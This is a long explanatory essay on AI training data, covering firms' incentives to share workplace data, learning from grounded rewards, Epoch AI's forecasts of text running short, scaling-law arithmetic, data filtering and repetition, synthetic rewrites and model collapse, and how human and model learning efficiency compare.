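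If the learner is that good, deciding what to collect is fairly simple, because the builder only has to record competent people doing the job. Organizing and paying for millions of recordings would be difficult, but it wouldn't require much insight into which skills a model lacks.

### Why firms might refuse to share their data

Davidson is less sure that organizations would agree to any of this. A company's private data often sets it apart from its competitors, and that advantage disappears if an AI company trains on the data and sells the resulting model to everyone. AI suppliers know businesses worry about this, and currently attract them by promising never to train on their data.

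He gives two reasons why firms might change their minds. The first is that a model trained on the data of many firms could create far more value across the economy than any of them could capture alone. An AI company could therefore offer a firm more than all its expected future profits, perhaps in its own shares, and still make a profit. The second reason, which he finds more convincing, is that a firm could insist that the AI company fine-tune a model on its data for its exclusive use. Learning would be slower because the AI company couldn't pool data from different firms, but once one firm in a competitive industry had adopted such a system, its rivals would find it hard not to follow. Davidson guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

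Davidson also explains how bargaining could fail even if everyone stood to gain. In Forethought's example, Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each make $1 a year from sandwiches. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's annual profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company controls the scarce ingredient and takes $4, leaving at most $1 for the two sellers, who used to make $2 between them. All three would gain by agreeing to sell together and split the proceeds, but under any split at least one of them receives $3 or less and could make $4 by backing out. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is.

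Companies may also refuse for more ordinary reasons. Executives may want to keep running their own businesses, or may overvalue their data. They may not trust an AI company to honour an exclusive deal, and their employees may resist. Many firms are also slow to adopt new technology. Davidson thinks the law is a weaker obstacle, because companies already share sensitive data with cloud providers and could have a model trained inside their own systems. He accepts, though, that the law could cause real delay in heavily regulated industries.

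Exclusive deals would produce many specialized models that no single company could combine. This matters a great deal if general intelligence means having every skill, but much less if it means being able to learn any of them. Buying the data outright would let one company combine it, but only if that company could pay more than the future profits of whole industries. Davidson's argument therefore favours the largest developers if data is bought outright, even though it makes the choice of data less important.

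### Learning from the results of one's own actions

David Silver, who played a central part in AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, also argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data will matter less, but for a different reason. They think human data can make a system competent at many things but probably can't, by itself, take it beyond people in important fields, because new theorems and inventions aren't in the existing data. An AI trained only on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem with spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton want AI systems to do the same.

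Silver and Sutton point to AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more from experience, by working with software that checks proofs. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a proof checker, like the rules of chess, gives a definite answer at once. They acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind never moved from simulations with precise goals to open-ended real-world problems.

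They propose replacing experts' judgements with what they call grounded rewards, which are measurements of what happens after the AI acts. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. A second network would choose and combine these measurements to suit the user's goal, then adjust the mixture if the user was dissatisfied. They hope this would let a small amount of human data guide a large amount of independent learning.

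This would remove much of the need for expert answers, but someone would still have to decide what counts as success. A tutor that learned only from exam results might produce students who pass Spanish exams but can't hold a conversation in the language. If the user notices the problem, their complaints should eventually correct it. Grounded rewards can also arrive as slowly as the court verdicts in Patel's example. A change in someone's health, for example, may take months to appear.

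Sutton disagrees with Davidson about where such learning should take place. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his former student Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They believe the world is so much more complex than any simulator that a system must keep updating what it knows from experience of the real world. Sutton agrees with Davidson that a system shouldn't depend on data people have chosen for it, but is closer to Reed in thinking it can't learn enough inside a data centre.

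Both men have since founded companies to pursue the idea. Sutton and Javed started Oak Lab, which aims to build an AI that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to lead Ineffable Intelligence in London. He has compared human data to a fossil fuel that provided a wonderful shortcut, and self-taught systems to a renewable source, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, the largest first round of venture funding ever in Europe, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Four of its six new co-founders came from DeepMind.

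Investors take the approach seriously, but their money isn't evidence that it works. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, some researchers at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI still think language models can go a long way. If Ineffable succeeded, it would show that a new company could build a superintelligence without Google's stock of data, though it might still need a large company's computers. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ineffable's infrastructure partner is Google Cloud.

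### Testing a learner without real jobs

Sutton's doubts about simulators also apply to Davidson's second phase, in which AI systems would develop their learning methods mostly on digital tasks. Researchers could see a method do well on those tasks without knowing whether it would work in a hospital or a factory. Reed makes a similar objection.

Davidson answers that researchers could develop a learning method on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, then measure how well it learned very different ones, such as the online game World of Warcraft, specialized accounting software and convoluted government computer systems. They would also test it on a few real-world tasks, and repeat the process until they found a method that transferred well. He adds that evolution shaped human learning for hunting on the savanna, without any test of reading or abstract mathematics, yet people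 can learn both.

The comparison with evolution is less reassuring than it seems, because human learning developed in the physical world and later proved useful for symbols. Davidson needs the opposite kind of transfer, in which a method develops mostly on symbols and then works in the physical world. His examples of successful algorithms, AlphaZero and the Transformer, may also be unrepresentative, since researchers remember them because they worked so widely.

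Digital tasks, even on very different subjects, are mostly "grindable", in Patel's sense, and give results quickly. A learning method might depend on these features and pass every digital test, then do badly in a job where feedback is slow and mistakes are permanent. Only tests under those conditions would reveal the problem. Testing whether a system can learn a job in three months takes three months, which allows four rounds a year.

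That would slow the plan down, but a company could test its method on a hundred jobs at once, and it always has one job, AI research, to test on. It could also hold back some of its workplace recordings and check whether the system predicts what the worker did next. This would be quick and cheap, but it couldn't show what would happen when the system made a different choice from the worker. To learn that, the company would need employers willing to let an unproven system make real decisions.

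## How much text exists, which of it to keep, and how far it stretches

Reed and Davidson disagree mostly about work records that don't exist yet. Pre-training relies on text that already exists, so researchers can estimate when it will run short. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published its current estimate in 2024. It estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. It gave an 80% chance that developers would first use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

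### Counting the text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) uses the size of Google's search index as a stand-in for that of the searchable web. It estimates that the index holds about 250 billion pages, but the number could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Multiplying the central values gives about 440 trillion tokens. The researchers repeated the calculation many times with values drawn from each range, which gave a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

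Villalobos and colleagues judged from earlier filtering experiments that developers could remove duplicates and discard all but 10% to 40% of this text without hurting performance much. They then multiplied the stock by between two and five, according to Epoch AI, because models can train on the same text several times. For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens leaves about 100 trillion, and training on those three times brings the total to about 300 trillion. The headline figure therefore already includes repetition, and the amount of distinct text worth training on is probably nearer 100 trillion tokens.

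The researchers estimate that social media and messaging services each hold roughly another 1,000 trillion tokens of private text, but using all of it would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half. No single developer could use it all, because competing companies hold the text and training on people's messages would violate their privacy. Paying people to write more isn't practical either. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

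### How much text a model needs

To estimate demand, Villalobos and colleagues used a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that came out of the same work:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average penalty per token on text the model wasn't trained on. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, each used once. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training set became, because no model can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by its limited training data. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to many small training runs.

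*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) did this with models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and found E = 1.35, A = 205, B = 16,597, α = 0.283 and β = 0.435. With these values, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens has a loss of about 2.7, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 15. Doubling the text would lower the loss by about 0.18, and doubling the size of the model would lower it by about 0.12, with smaller reductions from each further doubling.

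Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. A model with N parameters trained on D tokens therefore takes about C = 6ND operations, so for a given C, a larger model must be trained on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the loss for a given C is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 gives D = √(20C/6).

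Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A developer who used that many operations for pre-training alone and followed the rule would train a model of about 2 trillion parameters on about 41 trillion tokens. With a hundred times as much computing power, the model would have 20 trillion parameters and need about 410 trillion tokens, more than the central estimate of the stock.

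Epoch AI also finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, a training run needing 100 trillion tokens would come about one year after a run of Grok 4's size, and one needing 1,000 trillion about four years after it. A stock of text ten times larger than the low estimate would therefore last less than three years longer.

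Real models depart from the 20-token rule in both directions. The rule gives the best model for a given amount of training computation, but developers also pay each time someone uses the model, and smaller models are cheaper to run. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 per parameter. Epoch AI calculated that developers would use up the stock of text by 2027 if they generally trained at five times the recommended ratio, and by 2025 at a hundred times.

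A developer who is short of text can enlarge the model and keep the text fixed. Epoch AI calculates that this brings gains equal to at most a hundredfold increase in computing power before progress levels off. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best ratio also varies with the dataset and the training method, so the ratio of 20 is only a guide.

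### How the forecast has fared

When Epoch AI made its forecast, the largest training sets typically held about 10 trillion tokens, and Llama 3's held 15 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues found that training sets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would reach about 58 trillion to 86 trillion tokens by 2026. The sizes developers have disclosed are smaller. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) gives 36 trillion for one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports more than 32 trillion, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) 20.7 trillion.

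Other companies may have used more, since OpenAI and Google didn't report the size of the training sets for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Among the models with published figures, though, growth seems to have slowed sharply. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons why companies slowed the growth of pre-training. They ran out of chips, since a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 of them, and they found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance. Transformer calls this a pause rather than a halt.

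The forecast's window opened only in 2026, so it could still prove right. If the shortage comes late, a likely reason is that demand grew more slowly than expected. Epoch AI's previous forecast failed because developers learned to get more out of the available text than Epoch AI had assumed. In 2022 it expected them to run out of high-quality text by 2024, because it assumed that about half of such text had to come from books, papers and other curated sources, which limited the stock to about 10 trillion tokens. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections, which raised Epoch AI's estimate fivefold, and that models could usefully be trained on the same text more than once.

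### Choosing what to keep

Early filters followed simple rules. C4, a collection of web text, left out websites on a blocklist and pages containing certain words. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), C4's English text leaned heavily towards Wikipedia articles, patents and US news.

Developers now choose training text by experiment. They train several small models that differ only in the text they are trained on, compare how well the models predict unseen text and do on standard tests, and use the best selection for the large run. A classifier, a small program that scores every page for quality, often makes the selections. Developers built the open collections DCLM and FineWeb-Edu this way in 2024. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese project that reproduced the FineWeb-Edu method. Qwen3-32B, a fairly large language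 model, labeled examples, and the developers trained a much smaller model on those labels to choose the text. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), human experts helped define quality in their fields.

A stricter filter isn't always better. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple scored the pages of DCLM with DCLM's own classifier. They took the top 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% as the good text and mixed it in various proportions with text from the whole collection. They deliberately kept the good text scarce, with 26 million tokens in the top 1% and 982 million in the top 20%.

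The top 5% gave the best results in short runs, but the top 10% overtook it after about 5 billion tokens of training. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%, which means the better model gave the right token a probability about 1.6 times as high. The top 1% did badly because its text was repeated so many times. If a tenth of a 30-billion-token run comes from 26 million tokens, each one is used about 115 times, compared with about three times if it comes from 982 million.

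Sedova and colleagues measured the loss on the examples that had originally taught the classifier what good text looks like, so their result concerns one definition of quality and may not hold for general ability. It does show that the best filter depends on how long a developer trains the model. A selection that performs best in a small test may therefore be too narrow for the real run. DeepSeek's developers address this with a series of tests that increases both the size of the model and the amount of text. The best selection also changes as methods improve, and LLM-jp-4's developers switched to a better collection partway through pre-training.

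These experiments use little compute by frontier standards. Sedova and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models, the largest of which had 805 million parameters and was trained on about 80 billion tokens. Training that model took about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a millionth of Grok 4's total. A fairly small group can therefore learn a good deal about which text to keep, although only a large laboratory can check whether the findings hold for frontier-sized models.

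### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to stretch a fixed amount of text is to train a model on it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes were nearly as good as new text, and that more passes stopped helping by about 40. In their formula, extra passes can stop helping but can't make the model worse.

Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 passes over their text. They found that too many passes increase the loss, because the model begins to memorise the text. They therefore added a penalty to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest form, the penalty is P × R × N/U, where R is the number of passes after the first, N is the number of parameters, U is the number of different tokens, and P is a constant fitted to their results. Doubling the size of the model therefore doubles the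 penalty if the text and the number of passes stay the same.

Since memorising gets worse with every pass, a developer with plenty of computing power eventually does better with a larger model and fewer passes. In one test, Lovelace and colleagues had 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations to work with. The best choice under the Chinchilla law was a model of 700 million parameters trained for ten passes, while under their own law it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7, against 20.4 for the smaller one. Perplexity is the loss expressed as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between, so lower is better.

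Regularisation, which discourages memorising, can recover more of the value lost when training repeats the same text. One form is weight decay, which keeps pulling a model's parameters towards zero during training. Lovelace and colleagues found that using ten times the usual weight decay cut the penalty for repeating text by about 70%.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well a developer could do with 200 million tokens and unlimited computing power. With ordinary training, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. With weight decay about 30 times the usual setting, larger models kept improving, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as ordinary training would with 2.09 times as much text. Averaging the predictions of five such models raised that figure to 3.75 times. They estimated that it would reach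 5.17 times with no limit on the number or size of the models. Ordinary training already repeated the text as often as was useful, so these gains would come on top of the repetition that Epoch AI counted.

The gains require a lot of computation. By the paper's rule of thumb, each of the five models would make about 16 passes over the data, for a total of about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 11,000 times the amount the 20-token rule prescribes for 200 million tokens. Running five models at once also takes a lot of computation, but developers can avoid most of it by distilling them into one. Kim and colleagues trained a single model of 300 million parameters partly on text from eight models of the same size, and it kept 83% of the improvement.

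Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, obtained a smaller gain on top of strong weight decay. They trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on both the normal text and a copy with random tokens hidden, which makes it harder for the models to rely on memorised passages. They estimated that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. They also found that the Chinchilla law fits poorly when text is scarce. Under that law, a shortage raises the loss by the same amount for every size of model, but in their experiments it raised the loss more for larger models.

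Developers can repeat a scarce kind of text more times in training if they mix it with plenty of other text. Sedova and colleagues mixed small amounts of German with English and found that they could repeat the German up to 15 or 20 times before further repetition did harm. Larger models began to memorise sooner, but they still reached a lower loss.

These results come from models hundreds or thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and the gains may shrink as models grow. Qin and colleagues measured how much new text rereading can replace, and found a limit that falls with model size. For a model of 600 million parameters trained at 20 tokens per parameter, their formula implies that unlimited rereading is worth at most about four more collections of new text of the same size. The limit is about 1.5 collections for 7 billion parameters and 0.6 for 70 billion, though only the smallest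 of these three models is within the range they tested. Kim and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since their gains held steady from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, but that range is also far below frontier scale.

Even a large gain wouldn't delay a shortage for long. Under the 20-token rule, five times as much text is enough for 25 times as much computing power. Developers would reach that level of computing power in two years at the growth rate Epoch AI reports.

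### Rewritten text and model collapse

A developer can also have a model rewrite each page in a different form, such as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. Reading and rewriting a page takes about two-thirds as many operations as training a model of the same size on the rewrite. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes these operations in its calculation of how much of a training set should be rewrites.

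They first assumed that human text was plentiful and used rewrites by SmolLM2, an open-weight model of 1.7 billion parameters. They predicted from small runs that the best share of rewrites would rise with computing power, from under 10% to 32% at 10²² operations. They then trained a model of 22 billion parameters at that scale, and a 32% share did better than 0%, 50% or 100%. The model predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than SmolLM2 did, with about a tenth of the training.

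Part of this gain probably came from the 11 trillion tokens SmolLM2 was trained on, which included collections of mathematics and code richer than the human text in the experiment. For mathematics and code, the best share of rewrites eventually rose to 100%. A developer who uses such a model is partly relying on another developer's data, which is close to distillation.

The second experiment avoided this problem. Roberts and colleagues allowed only 5 billion tokens of human text and trained the rewriting model on the same text, so it had no outside source of facts. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the model trained with rewrites still beat the best one trained on human text alone. The gain must therefore have come from learning the existing text better.

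Qin and colleagues are less optimistic and expect paraphrasing to be ineffective in models of 7 billion parameters or more, but they extrapolated this from models no larger than 600 million. The 22-billion-parameter training run by Roberts and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because the model that produced its rewrites had been trained on far more text than it was given to rewrite. Neither study tested a large model with both a fixed supply of text and a rewriter trained only on that supply.

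Synthetic text can also make models worse. In 2023 Shumailov and colleagues described "model collapse", which happens when each new model trains on the previous model's output. The models lose information about the original human text, and their output becomes more uniform and less realistic. If each model learns from a million sentences drawn from the last one, an expression that appears on average once in a million sentences has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample. If it is missing, later models can't learn it.

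The main reply is that developers can keep the human text. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original, and the new model did better than the first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had argued in 2024 that self-generated text could help in some circumstances, but Kim and colleagues note that those earlier comparisons did not hold computing power or data equal. Roberts and colleagues' second experiment also supports this reply. Collapse is therefore much less of a danger for a developer who adds carefully made text to human text than for one who repeatedly replaces human text with a model's output.

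Developers have less control over synthetic text that other people put on the web. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's systems alone were producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. DeepSeek's developers filter out model-generated pages that add little information, including poor machine translations. Roberts and colleagues used only web files from before 2023 for their human text. That is a reasonable precaution in an experiment, but a developer who did the same would miss everything people have written since.

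### Whom a shortage would hurt most

A shortage of public text would affect the largest developers first. A laboratory with a fiftieth of the computing power behind Grok 4 needs about 6 trillion tokens under the 20-token rule, less than the 7 trillion in Nemotron-CC, an open collection. Such a laboratory can keep improving its models by buying more chips, while one that has used all the public text gets less from each additional chip. The larger laboratory's lead in pre-training should therefore shrink unless, like Google, it has greater access to the web.

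The largest developers are best equipped to cope with a shortage of text. They can train bigger models on the same text, average several models, or rewrite their whole collection, none of which a poorer competitor can do on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, while Kim and colleagues put the growth of web text at 3% a year. As that gap widens, the differences between laboratories will depend more on how well they can use computing power to make up for limited text. But every known way of doing this has diminishing returns, so the developers with the most computing power would probably stay ahead by less than if text were unlimited.

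That applies to general text in widely used languages. The multilingual version of C4 contains 2.7 trillion tokens of English but only 600,000 of Javanese, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. Training on the Javanese text 20 times would give a model just 12 million tokens, and rewriting it couldn't add facts that the original lacks. In a case like this, whoever can obtain more text has the advantage, and extra computing power helps much less.

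## How much data a new skill takes

A shortage of text matters largely because models need far more of it than people do to learn. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. He puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, about 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 model on 36 trillion tokens, about 180,000 times what a person takes in by adulthood.

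If models have to learn this way, someone must find an enormous amount of data for each skill they need. Others reply that most of the gap comes from comparing unlike things, and that a model that already knows a lot can learn more from very little data.

### What the ratio counts

Patel's figure for people includes only words, but a child also sees, touches and moves. Patel accepts that a person's sensory experience might amount to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. By that estimate, the Qwen3 model's training data is only about 100 to 4,000 times as large.

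Counting bits instead of tokens reverses the result. In 2006 Koch and colleagues recorded signals from the retinas of guinea pigs and estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A child is awake for roughly 200 million seconds by the age of 12, so one eye would send about 2 × 10¹⁵ bits in that time. If a token of English carries about 4 bits, the model's 36 trillion tokens carry about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this measure the child has received about 14 times as much data as the model.

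*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, rejects this way of counting because most of what people sense is repetitive. Someone at a desk sees almost the same screen from one second to the next. Gwern adds that attempts to measure the information in images, video or sound usually find it equivalent to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

People who lack a sense provide a more direct test. Sight probably supplies most of the brain's sensory data, so people born blind miss most of it, and deafblind people miss even more. Yet Patel points out that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and Gwern makes a similar point about their ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language.

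This is good evidence that the volume of sights and sounds doesn't explain human intelligence, but it doesn't show that words alone are enough, because a deafblind person still handles objects, moves around and learns what happens as a result. Patel's point about deaf people is also weaker than it looks, because he gives no measurement and a deaf child in a signing family may see about as much language as a hearing child hears.

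People can also choose what to learn about, while a model in pre-training takes whatever text comes next. In theory, a learner that always asked the most useful question would need far less data. Gwern doubts that this explains much, because children don't seem to choose especially useful data. They watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game or computer largely at random.

### What people already know when they start

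People usually bring prior knowledge to a new task, but researchers often compare them with networks that start with none. In 2018 Dubey and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps in a simple video game with platforms, ladders and dangers to avoid. They made versions of the game that hid different kinds of familiar cues. One version replaced recognizable objects with plain blocks. Others used the background to disguise which surfaces a player could use, or turned the whole game on its side.

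People finished the original game in under 2 minutes, but took more than 20 when the researchers hid all the main cues about objects at once. They explored almost at random, and many resorted to memorizing what had worked. The researchers also tested a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game of the same kind. Hiding most of these cues made little difference to the program, which had never relied on them.

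Familiar cues therefore made people at least ten times as fast at this game. Their prior knowledge probably helped more than that, since people playing the hardest version still understood that objects persist and that keystrokes move a character. But people learn much of what they know about ladders and keys during their own lives, and the estimates of human data already include that experience, so only inherited knowledge would add to them.

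Patel argues that people can't inherit anything like a trained model because the human genome is too small. It has about 3 billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, while he estimates that frontier models have around 5 trillion parameters, which take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely produced good settings for learning and good goals to learn from, and that each person does the learning itself during their lifetime.

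A small amount of inherited information could still reduce the data a learner needs. In 2026 Lee and colleagues trained a language model on about 160 million tokens of patterns produced by simple rules on a grid before training it on text. The model then learned from text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one without this preparation. It also did better than a model first trained on ten times as much web text. A short program can generate all the patterns, so a useful head start doesn't need much storage. But the saving was tiny compared with a ratio of 180,000.

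A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel calculates that even with 16 years of everyday experience added, the total is at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. Part of the difference arises because a car's software has to run on a small onboard computer, and smaller models need more data to reach the same level. But no existing method could produce a competent driver from 16 years of ordinary experience and 20 hours at the wheel. If one could, the car companies would presumably have used it. Patel gives a similar example from robotics. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work.

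Networks do better in some narrow comparisons. In 2024 Wang and colleagues gave EfficientZero V2 about two hours of play at each of 26 Atari games, and its median score was 1.29 times the human score. The program learned to predict how each game would respond to its moves, then used those predictions to plan and to get more training out of the same play. But it beat people at only 15 of the 26 games. It did very badly at some games that require long exploration to find rare rewards, such as Private Eye, where it scored about 100 and people score about 70,000.

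Gwern concludes from comparisons of this kind that networks learn from small amounts of data roughly as well as people do, which makes it puzzling that pre-training needs so much. The way he sets up some of these comparisons favors the networks. For example, he compares AlphaZero's practice games with all the games that human professionals have ever played, although no professional has played more than a small share of those.

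### How much a larger model could save

The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If each synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is about 20 times the size of the frontier models Patel has in mind. Larger models learn more from each token, so some people expect a big enough model to learn as efficiently as a person.

The Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, makes it possible to calculate how much data this would save. For a fixed amount of computing power, a model with 1% more parameters must train on about 1% less text. The extra parameters reduce the size term, A/N^α, by about α percent of its value. The missing text increases the data term, B/D^β, by about β percent of its value. A developer has found the best balance when the two changes cancel out:

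αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The size term is then β/α times the data term. Together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β, which is all of the loss that the developer could still remove. If the number of parameters grows without limit, the size term disappears. The model can then reach the same loss with a smaller amount of text, D′, which satisfies

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Rearranging this gives the saving:

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

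Hoffmann and colleagues found α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so giving a model unlimited parameters would cut the text it needs by a factor of 1.82 raised to the power 3.57, or about 8.5. Patel gives "~10" without deriving it, which is slightly high. He also says that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. The values that Qin and colleagues fitted, α = 0.283 and β = 0.435, also give about 8.5, which supports him.

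A model 20 times larger, about the size of the brain by this count, would need only about 4.5 times less text. Even the full factor of 8.5 would reduce the ratio only from 180,000 to about 21,000. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

The calculation assumes that developers would train the larger model in the usual way. It uses the Chinchilla formula, which describes models trained on each token once, so it leaves out the data savings that Kim and colleagues got from stronger weight decay and from averaging several models. The formula's constants also come from models far smaller than the brain.

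Gwern proposes training an enormous model on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset, with much larger adjustments at each step than developers normally use. He expects such a model to memorize little, perform poorly until late in training, and then settle on solutions that generalize as human ones do. He calls the proposal speculative, and the test he suggests would require a model with several trillion parameters.

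The factor of 8.5 is therefore a limit on what size alone can do with today's training methods. It does not apply to a better learning method, so it is compatible with Davidson's view, which relies on finding one.

### The cost of one more skill

A company can reuse a pre-trained model for many purposes, so the claim depends less on the total amount of text than on how much data each further skill takes. Patel thinks models are inefficient at learning new skills too. He argues that even if pre-training only makes up for what evolution gave people, a pre-trained model needs 100 professors to teach it a new programming language, while an educated person doesn't.

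Prior knowledge can't easily explain this difference, because by then the model has read far more than any student. But Patel bases his claim on what laboratories buy, and he cites no experiment in which people and models received the same lessons.

Models can also learn some things from a prompt alone. A frontier model can often use an invented notation correctly after seeing one example. It can read the documentation for unfamiliar software once and then write programs that work with it, or adopt a codebase's conventions within a session. Someone who watched only these sessions might think the model learned about as efficiently as a person.

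The amount of data a new skill takes depends on how the model learns it. A prompt can be enough if the skill is close to what the model already knows and fits within one session. Otherwise, developers have to train the skill into the parameters, and how much data they need depends on whether that training also improves skills they didn't train.

### Whether practice at one task improves others

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta tested this in four text-based settings for AI agents: household chores, online shopping, science laboratory experiments, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes to a target. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on examples from every setting except Sokoban, then trained a separate copy in each setting by reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each copy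 completed.

| Setting used for practice | Household | Shopping | Sokoban | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Household | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Shopping | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| Science | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Every copy improved greatly at what it practised and got worse at everything else. The losses were uneven, and similarity between tasks didn't explain the differences. Household chores and laboratory experiments involve similar actions, yet practice at chores cut the science score from 18.0% to 10.0%, while practice at the abstract box puzzle cut it only to 13.0%. Liu and colleagues found that copies kept more of their other skills when practice involved long plans and detailed descriptions of each situation. They call this evidence indicative because they had only four settings.

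They then tested part of the explanation by adding irrelevant details to the descriptions, such as a monitor showing a shopping page in a household scene. This raised the overall success rate on tasks the models had not practised by 6% to 43% in relative terms, depending on the setting and the starting model. The choice of data therefore mattered, but a developer who collected the most realistic tasks would have chosen badly.

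In a second experiment on how narrow training affects other skills, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (*Breaking Barriers*, 2025) trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each. They trained one copy on mathematics, another on programming, and the third on questions from other fields that required knowledge and reasoning. They then gave all three the same 16 tests. Training on mathematics raised the mathematics score by 3.13 percentage points and lowered the combined score in the other areas by 1.81 points. It helped with programming but not with the tests of law, finance and medicine.

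The result depended partly on the starting model. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 points in other subjects. Both gains were statistically significant, so in this case training in one subject did improve others.

Hu and colleagues also compared 18 published models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the areas they had trained on and lost 3.19 points in the others. Some of these scores may reflect the format of a model's answers more than its ability. One model trained on finance scored 1.28% on PubMedQA, a medical test, and its predecessor scored 3.26%. PubMedQA's answers are "yes", "no" or "maybe", so guessing would get about a third of them right. Both models must often have answered in a form that the grading program couldn't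 use.

In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), after training on code, a model that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions often formatted its answers to other questions so that the grader couldn't find them. A version that could already follow instructions improved on most of the other tests after the same kind of training. Training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made programming worse.

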